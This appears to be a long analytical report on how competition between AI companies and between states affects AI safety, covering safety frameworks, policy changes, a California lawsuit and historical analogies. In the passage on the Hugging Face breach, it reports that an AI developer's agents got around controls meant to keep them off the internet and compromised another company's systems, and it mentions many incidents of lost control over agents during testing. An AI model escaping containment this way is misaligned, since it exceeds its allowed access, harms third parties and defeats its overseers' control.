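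The models also assume that a catastrophe would strike every competitor, which gives each a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason may not be enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when developers deploy their systems. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next week, a developer faces the same possible loss whether or not it deploys this week, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, danger can stop the race because a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too. Fear of disaster therefore restrains a developer only if the developer believes that holding back would make disaster less likely.

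Many of the harms people fear from AI would not hit its developers. If criminals used an AI system to shut down hospitals in a distant country, every AI company could keep operating. The firms in these models have no reason to slow down for such a danger, even at a hazard rate far above 7%.

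## What AI companies do under competitive pressure

Models of AI races assume that a developer gives up some safety to keep up with its rivals. Showing that a real company has done this is hard, because companies would make mistakes, underrate dangers and run short of staff even without rivals.

Suppose a company releases a model after a week of testing, and criminals then use it to write malware. The company may have hurried because a competitor was about to release something similar, or it may have thought a week was enough. A good example of competitive pressure would show that the company had set itself a standard, such as a month of testing, and departed from it because of a rival. Evidence of the rival's influence is usually missing, since few managers write down that they skipped a test to beat a competitor.

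Anthropic has reported some lapses that do not seem to have involved pressure from rivals. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of its safety policy, a 2024 review found that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The one round was late because staff took extra time to improve the tests. Anthropic then allowed up to six months between rounds instead of three, so a looser rule does not always mean that a company is taking less care.

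### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some of these promises depend on what other developers do:

- In September 2023, Anthropic's first policy allowed for looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.
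- In its policy of May 2025, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, or was about to. The company's notes on its 2025 revisions do not mention the footnote, so it probably dates from October 2024.
- In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
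- In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."
- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and replaced it with promises that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic justified the footnote by arguing that it would add little risk if someone else was already creating a serious one. That may be true of each company separately, but five companies that each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster together add about five points. Anthropic did promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act.

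Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism. The clause came with conditions. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but this condition ties its standard to that of the least careful company. If a rival's safeguards were half as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still meet it. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that was met.

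Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice since February 2025. The company says the September 2025 version sharpens its definitions of critical capabilities, and in April 2026 it added more capability levels to track. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version is an improvement but still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

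These clauses apply only to the companies' voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both address legal requirements, such as those in California's law on frontier developers, in separate documents, and a company is not excused from following a law because a competitor breaks it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to stop training any model as capable as one it could not yet secure, and to resume only when it had the necessary protection. As a last resort, it would have deleted the dangerous model's weights. The company dropped these commitments in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing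 ahead."

Anthropic itself cites competition as a reason to limit its safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and will not promise to do the second alone.

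Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

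Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that people who warn about competition fear most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. But a company can pause without a policy, and the old commitment was valuable because it limited the company's freedom to carry on.

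The change is good evidence that competition weakens companies' promises, but weaker evidence that it affects their conduct. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and the others do not, "has not yet arisen". So, by its own account, it had not released a model with fewer safeguards because of a rival. It has since slowed down at least once without waiting for its rivals, when it delayed the training of its next model in November 2026. Competition may not have been the only reason for the change. Anthropic had also come to think that long lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and some of the protections it recommends for the industry would have been very hard to achieve on its own.

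Outsiders disagreed about how bad the change was. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. The earlier footnote had warned that Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but most readers of a policy built around pausing would not have expected a footnote to become the main principle. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund weigh the greater honesty about what one company can do against the danger that others will weaken their own commitments in response. The honesty has some value, because governments are worse off relying on a promise the company would abandon under pressure than knowing that there is no promise.

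### A threshold reached

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) came under a different kind of strain in 2026. It has a "Critical" threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reached that threshold, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring took about 20% more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

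This does not show that OpenAI broke its rule, which required a halt only until the company had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI left the hardest part of the standard unwritten until a valuable model depended on it. The resulting standard may be fair, but the company had an incentive to choose one the model could meet. OpenAI's explanation does not mention any rivals. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the new safeguards as guiding the company's pace.

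The 20% figure matters because the argument about competition requires that precautions take substantial resources away from other work. If the monitoring applied to all of a company's work, a rival without it could do 20% more with the same chips. OpenAI accepted this overhead, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from several months to a few days. The newspaper, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

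Eight sources are a lot for such a story, so the cut in testing time is believable, but it is harder to tell how much safety the company lost. An automated test that runs overnight may cover more than a person could in a month, but it will probably miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's framework from the same month also attributes the faster schedule to advances in training that let the company improve its models more often. The cut was reportedly linked to competition with rivals, but OpenAI had not promised a fixed testing period, so there is no clear standard for judging it.

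Late or missing safety reports don't by themselves show that competition made a company less careful. In July 2023 leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, a summary of what the model can do and how the company tested it, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both answers depend on a narrow reading of the promise, since the public could already use the models. But a company may publish late because it tested late or hadn't finished the document, and neither company said that pressure from competitors was a reason.

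*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, moving safety staff into other teams could increase or reduce their influence, so we would need to know what happened to their work to judge the effect.

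### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its development and testing of dangerous models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly building advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of deceiving the public about safety. The state calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the community shares. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices.

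According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. No court has ruled on these claims. An incident could be anything from an agent reading the wrong file to an attack on another company, so the totals alone do not show how much danger the public was unaware of.

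In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems as well as some of its own research systems. Hugging Face found that the intrusion had reached five customer datasets. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

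The state can win without showing that competition caused OpenAI's conduct, because the law on unfair business practices is about what a company did and told the public. The case is more likely to show whether OpenAI fell below a standard than why. If it goes to trial, internal messages about release dates and competitors could become public, and they would be better evidence of motive than anything available now.

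If every developer has the same problem, as OpenAI says in its defence, the cause may be that nobody yet knows how to control such agents. In that case, less competition would not have prevented the attack. But every major developer is also competing, so the shared problem does not show whether competition is part of the cause.

### What executives say they would do

AI company leaders stated what they want most directly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei was firmer. Fudenberg and Koh quote him as saying, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But he thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

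In September, after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin, a former US Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and that investors make it worse. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the announcements.

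Hassabis and Amodei said they would rather stop if everyone else did, which fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. If they meant it, the main obstacle is doubt about whether the others would stop, which inspection could reduce. But supporting a joint pause in an interview is easy, particularly for someone who thinks it will never happen, and a company that sincerely wants everyone to stop might still be tempted to cheat once they had.

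The statements are evidence against an alternative explanation, that developers move fast only because they think it is safe. Someone who thought the present pace was safe would have little reason to prefer a slower one.

### How safety can pay

Many of the people an AI company depends on have good reasons to reward safety. A bank will hesitate to give an agent access to its accounts if the developer's other agents have broken into computers. The best researchers can choose where to work, and a company that frightens them may lose them to a competitor. Courts can take away profits, and insurers can demand precautions, as fire insurers did with electric wiring. A company that caused a disaster might also bring strict regulation on the whole industry, and the leading companies would have the most to lose.

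On this view, OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is what one would expect from a competitive market. The company accepted the cost of more monitoring, and Martin reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay its sale of shares. Giving up computing power or postponing a trillion-dollar listing is much better evidence of caution than a speech.

But these pressures work only on what outsiders can see. If California is right about the number of incidents, the public knew of at most a third of them, and customers cannot avoid a company over incidents they have never heard of. Insurers have also been less eager to police AI than fire insurers were to police wiring. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. A company without cover bears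 its own losses, which may make it more careful, but no insurer inspects its work.

The penalties may be small too. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for such a company. But the court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misled customer as one, and having to surrender profits could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

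### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can deliberately strengthen the rewards for safety through a "race to the top". The company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it is possible, and uses something like market forces to make competitors adopt it. Amodei distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

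Recruitment is Amodei's main example. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

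This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, but his rivals provide some support for it. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of two kinds of safety report "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", and it credited Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its first. These companies might all have written frameworks eventually, but at least some practices spread between competitors.

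The practices that spread this way are likely to be visible and fairly cheap. A job applicant can ask whether a company publishes safety reports, but cannot easily find out whether the tests behind them are any good. Anthropic's own commitment to match competitors' safeguards is also limited. The company will make a "significant effort" to match a much better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Companies can also copy each other's escape clauses. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had one by April 2025, although there is no evidence that any of them copied another.

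A more serious objection is that a safety-minded company has to build powerful AI to have this influence. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Every better model Anthropic releases gives its competitors something to catch up with. Suppose Anthropic's example makes each new generation of AI 20% less dangerous than it would have been, but the faster race leaves less time for safety work and makes each generation 25% more dangerous. The two effects would then cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

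Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example has influenced other companies, or how much its success has sped up the race. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports his strategy, and he writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. How much the acceleration matters depends on whether OpenAI and Google would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic. Amodei's position has become harder to defend as the race has sped up. He seems to accept this, because he now asks for laws to limit the pace as well as relying on example.

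### Competition in other fields

The evidence from AI companies consists of a few cases, none of which shows what the same company would have done with fewer rivals. Researchers in two other fields had enough data to compare people who faced more competition with people who faced less.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their structures in a public database that records objective measures of quality, such as how well a structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure had looked before anyone solved it. The structures that had looked most important attracted more teams, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

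Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would also lower the quality of their structures. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large structural genomics projects, whose jobs depended less on being first to publish. Among them, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. An early version of the paper put the cost of improving the rushed structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

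Biologists' races to determine protein structures are probably the best evidence that racing lowers the quality of technical work even when the people doing it are skilled and care about the result. AI researchers are also skilled and care about their results, and the first to develop a new capability likewise get the most credit. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the consequences of poor work. Another scientist can redo a poor protein structure, and the biologists who published it risk little beyond some embarrassment. An AI company whose model causes a disaster could go out of business, so it has a reason to be careful that the biologists did not have.

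Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million car emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more of the cars they tested, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car had failed. Drivers wanted a pass and the law limited what garages could charge, so garages competed by being illegally lenient, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in this.

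The garages are a good comparison for harms to people other than the customer. A customer who wants an AI agent to finish a job may prefer one that asks for permission less often and refuses fewer requests, even if it is more dangerous to others. The comparison fails where customers and the public want the same thing. For example, customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so competition should make such accidents rarer.

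The study applies even more closely to the people who check AI systems, since garages that test cars are also inspectors whose customers can go elsewhere. Anthropic now has outsiders review its risk reports. It chooses the reviewers, although the trust that helps oversee the company has the power to approve the choice. If such reviews become a business, with many firms competing for a few rich clients, a reviewer who fails a model may lose the next contract to one who would have passed it.

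## How rivalry between states adds to the pressure

A government can force companies to be more careful, as Congress did with steamboat owners in 1852. But a government competing with another state may not want to slow its own companies down. Unlike the steamboat owners, it also worries that its rival might attack it.

Henshall wrote that the countries that took up steam overtook the others economically and conquered some of them. A government that expects the same of AI has a strong reason to hurry, because a conquered country may never catch up. But the claim about steam is only partly right. Britain had defeated its main rivals for control of India by 1818, when its steam engines still supplied less power than its water wheels and steamships were a novelty. Steam was more useful in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, when a few steamers towed British sailing warships up Chinese rivers.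 That was a narrow use, and it came well before steam had its largest effect on the British economy.

### What electricity did to armed forces

Historians have written little about electricity's effect on military power. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied that effect in *Engines of power* (2023) to see how a general-purpose technology affects the balance between states. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University, and Dafoe works on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind.

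People in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce terrible new weapons. One writer predicted electric rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful enough electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. Nobody built such rays, but armies and navies did use electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. On the new battleships of the early twentieth century, electric range finders and communications let officers direct all the heavy guns from one place, so the ships could hit targets much further away. In the First World War, Britain used radio intelligence to track German submarines.

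Electricity also affected military power through factories. The redesigned plants that raised American productivity in the 1920s could mass-produce weapons, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together. The country's size alone would have given it an advantage, but Ding and Dafoe cite a study of hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987 which found that countries with more productive economies also fought more effectively.

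Both effects took decades. These are some of the dates that Ding and Dafoe give for early and late adopters:

| Use of electricity | Introduced | In widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) |
| Electrically powered guns in the American army | 1950s | 1960s |

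Some of the delay came from senior officers. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because its senior officers thought radio threatened their authority on board. Skilled staff were also hard to keep. In the years leading up to 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills could earn about $100.

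An army therefore depended on its country's electrical industry. Russia's army tried hard to electrify. It paid for research and trained scientists, and its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported vital parts, which it could not replace when the war cut off supplies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. German listeners intercepted unencrypted Russian marching orders, and Germany captured 100,000 men.

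Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so its weak electrical industry might not be the real explanation. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses, and found that Russia did much better with them. It launched the first submarine that could lay mines, and its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea. General poverty or a backward military culture is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. But the comparison covers only two countries, and it is imperfect because Russian submarines also suffered from the country's dependence on German diesel-electric engines.

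Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow the same course. They think it will matter more for intelligence, communications and supplies than for robot weapons, and that armed forces will gain most if they can draw on many ordinary AI engineers rather than a few exceptional ones. They also think AI may widen the gap between strong and weak militaries if the strongest have the best civilian industries behind them, whereas other scholars had argued that civilian technology spreads quickly and narrows the gap. They expect the full military effect of AI to come as late as the 2050s, about four decades after the breakthroughs of the early 2010s that today's models build on.

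That date now looks late. Civilians have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity, and American forces have agreements to use leading models on their classified networks. But installing a model is an early step, more like the British navy fitting its first radio sets in 1900 than having a working network in 1914. If AI spread at the same pace as naval radio, it would be in widespread military use by about 2040. Ding and Dafoe accept that one historical case can't settle the matter, and that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act on their own.

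### A marathon or a sprint

If AI does resemble electricity, a country gains little by inventing it first. Ding argues this at length in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), the book's central claim is that countries rise to the top by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries, rather than by dominating a few leading ones. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding gave the example of the Soviet Union, which he considers a leader in electrical innovation, though the United States had spread electricity further through its economy by 1970. He would judge a country's strength in AI partly by whether small businesses in Iowa or Qinghai can use what the leading laboratories produce.

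Ding calls this competition a "diffusion marathon." He says many American security officials instead picture an "innovation sprint," in which the first country to build AGI wins a permanent advantage within a few years. He finds a similar fascination with invention in Beijing. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) describes a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping stressed the power of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history.

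On Ding's view, a few months of extra testing cost a country very little. At its peak, electricity added about one percentage point a year to American growth. A country that went through the same surge a year late would have been about 1% poorer during it than if it had started on time. That is a real loss, but too small to justify risking a catastrophe.

Ding's view doesn't fully remove the pressure. A government that sees the competition as a marathon may still push hospitals, power companies and its own armed forces to adopt AI before they know how to use it safely. Jackson (2026) gives a partial answer in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that countries are competing to accumulate the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so good risk management is itself a national advantage. This argument holds for accidents whose costs fall on the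 country that caused them, but it is weaker for a disaster that hits everyone, because the careless country then loses no more than its rivals do.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer doubts that anyone can be said to have won the electricity race. Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, responds by describing a belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI will use recursive self-improvement to extend its lead. People who hold this belief argue that AI differs from electricity, which could not improve itself.

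A short lead could become decisive if AI progress sped up. If two countries' AI doubles in capability every 12 months and one country is six months ahead, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the other's. If recursive self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month for both countries, the same six-month lead would make the leader's AI 64 times as capable (2 to the power of 6). The follower would still be only six months behind, but it might not survive the six months it needed to reach the leader's current level.

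A state that leads in AI must still turn that lead into a military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories have to build. Against a nuclear power, the leading state would also need a way to stop retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to stop retaliation, even by AI far more capable than people. The leading state might also lose its lead through spying.

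Several kinds of evidence would help show whether the race is a sprint or a marathon. If it is a sprint, the gap between the leading country's models and the follower's should start to widen once AI does most of the research, and the follower should no longer be able to close it by copying. The leader should also begin to get results outside AI, such as new weapons or much cheaper manufacturing, within months of each advance. If Ding is right that it is a marathon, the gap should stay narrow or close again each time it widens, while countries with similar models draw apart according to how well their businesses use them.

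So far the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed narrow. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the difference in performance between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, but the figure comes from an American university. The figure may understate the American lead, because leading developers have stronger models they haven't released, and because models with near-perfect scores on a test can still differ a lot on harder work.

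American agencies have accused Chinese developers of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, some of China's progress depends on having American models to copy. That would make it hard for China to overtake the United States, but also hard for the United States to get far ahead with any model it sells.

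This evidence favours the marathon for now. A government may still race, because it might not notice a widening gap until it was too late to respond. If officials think there is even a 5% chance that losing the sprint means permanent subjection, they may see racing as insurance. But racing also adds to the risks. Rendall and colleagues argue that the winner might lose control of the AI it had hurried to build, in which case coming first would protect nobody.

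### How fear leads to war

Governments can end up in a dangerous rivalry even if each wants only to be safe. Suppose the American armed forces use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. Chinese officials can't tell whether the AI is also searching for flaws in Chinese software, so they build a similar system to protect themselves, which alarms the Americans in turn. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

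AI probably makes the dilemma worse because its capabilities are hard to measure. A satellite can photograph missile launchers, but it can't show how capable the models in a data centre are. A government that has to guess will often assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues add that two governments could go to war because they judge the balance of power differently and each expects to win. One might not know, for example, that the other's hackers had already broken into its systems.

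A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and domination by a rival at 0. It has an even chance of winning a war now, and the war would do damage equivalent to a loss of 30 whether it won or lost. Attacking is worth 20 on average (0.5 × 100 − 30), so the government does better by attacking if it thinks its rival is otherwise more than 80% likely to dominate it soon. If striking first raised its chance of victory to 80%, attacking would be worth 50, and the threshold would fall to 50%.

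The result depends heavily on the cost of war. At a cost of 60, which still seems low for a nuclear war, a war with even odds is worth −10, and the government never gains by attacking, however sure it is of losing the race. This is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would start a war over AI. But AI might make a nuclear war seem winnable. Nuclear powers deter attack by keeping submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy can't find. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find them, or could run a missile defence that stopped nearly every missile. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of this kind could make a government quick to shoot in a crisis.

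*Against racing to AGI* predicts that states in a race will consider both sabotage and armed attack to avoid being subjugated by a rival's AI. Sabotage is more likely than war because it is cheaper and easier to deny. A government that expected sabotage might hide its data centres and shut out foreign inspectors, which would make it harder to check whether it was keeping to an agreement.

Faster weapons also add danger by leaving people less time to think. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to decide whether a missile warning might be false. If an enemy's AI could plan and carry out an attack in less time than that, a government might decide that only a machine could respond quickly enough. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are falling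 behind.

Several governments have promised that people will keep control of nuclear launches. These promises are worth having, but a person with two minutes to decide and only an AI system's summary of the evidence may not add much judgement. The system may be wrong in ways the person would not notice under such pressure, and an enemy may have found a way to mislead it. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, argues that an AI programmed to treat governments as purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

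AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might correct human misjudgements, help monitor arms control and create enough wealth to ease some causes of conflict. Governments would need time to learn when to trust AI with such work, and they would have less of it in a race.

### Is it an arms race?

Many critics object to calling this competition an arms race, because most AI is not a weapon and an arms race needs at least two sides trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the criticism that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. On this view, people in the West promote the story, while the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

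The criticism has some support. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still did not think China was determined to race to AI far beyond human ability.

But the evidence is less clear than it was. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* compares the wording of Chinese plans. In 2017, the Chinese term now used for AGI could safely be read as "general-purpose AI". China's 2026 Five-Year Plan uses the same term but distinguishes AGI from large general-purpose models, which makes the older reading difficult. More Chinese scientists also see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, though most do not seem to expect a sudden explosion driven by software alone. Naming AGI as a goal in a plan is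 still well short of a crash programme to reach it first.

Talk of a race can help start one. If American officials say the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials have to consider what happens to China if the Americans win. They may then spend more on AI, and the Americans can point to the spending as proof that they were right. This has probably happened to some extent, but it would be hard to show how much, because China had commercial and military reasons to develop AI whatever anyone in Washington said.

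Companies also have reasons to encourage such talk. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has written that it is important to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", both of which would suit Meta. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how people in the United States and China use the idea of an arms race to argue against regulation.

### American policy

American export controls are good evidence that the government sincerely fears falling behind. The limits on chips cost American companies sales in a very large market, and a government that only wanted to please its technology companies would have relaxed them long ago. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces the controls from the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei to President Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy of strict limits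 on a few important technologies. It adds that the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models. In the South China Morning Post in May 2026, Cao and Ji described the crowds that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia drew in Beijing when Trump had to choose between tightening the controls and relaxing them.

The controls may make AI safer or more dangerous. If they keep China well behind, American developers can spend longer on testing. If they convince China's leaders that the United States wants to keep their country weak, they give China a reason to hurry and to build its own chips. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, warns that moving as fast as possible at home while denying China as much technology as possible could produce results far worse than the threat this approach is supposed to prevent.

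The government is also hurrying to put AI into military use. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A memorandum that Trump signed in June ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster and to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* lists "technological overmatch against every adversary" as one aim.

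The memorandum also contains safeguards, requiring systems to be robust and controllable and keeping commanders accountable for their use. Companies need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their tools during an operation. But a developer that discovered a dangerous fault would also have to wait for permission to fix it, and its model might keep running in the meantime.

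On 2 June Trump signed a separate order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models. The final order shortened this voluntary review to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the change as a victory for the AI industry in its campaign against heavier oversight. The order is therefore better evidence of the companies' influence than of fear of China. The White House said the order would help keep the United States the global leader in AI, but it didn't give this as the reason for shortening the review.

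Other American politicians have named China as a reason for lighter rules. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether AI should slow down or face tighter regulation, he replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins." Two days later, as Qi reports, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the country's edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

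These statements show that rivalry is a popular argument against regulation, but some of the people who use it might oppose regulation anyway. Cruz and Johnson are both Republicans, whose party usually favours lighter rules for business. A politician who supported strict rules for AI until the Chinese threat changed their mind would be better evidence that rivalry weakens support for regulation. Fear of a rival also does not oblige a government to leave its companies alone. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a more mixed position than Johnson, saying that it was important to stay ahead of China but that AI companies should be accountable for what they create.

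The Biden administration also feared China, as the Trump administration did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites two journalists who wrote that Biden's senior officials talked publicly about ethics and jobs, but privately calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting ahead. This is the journalists' summary of background conversations, so it may be oversimplified. If it is roughly right, the rivalry influenced two administrations with very different views on regulation.

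### Chinese policy

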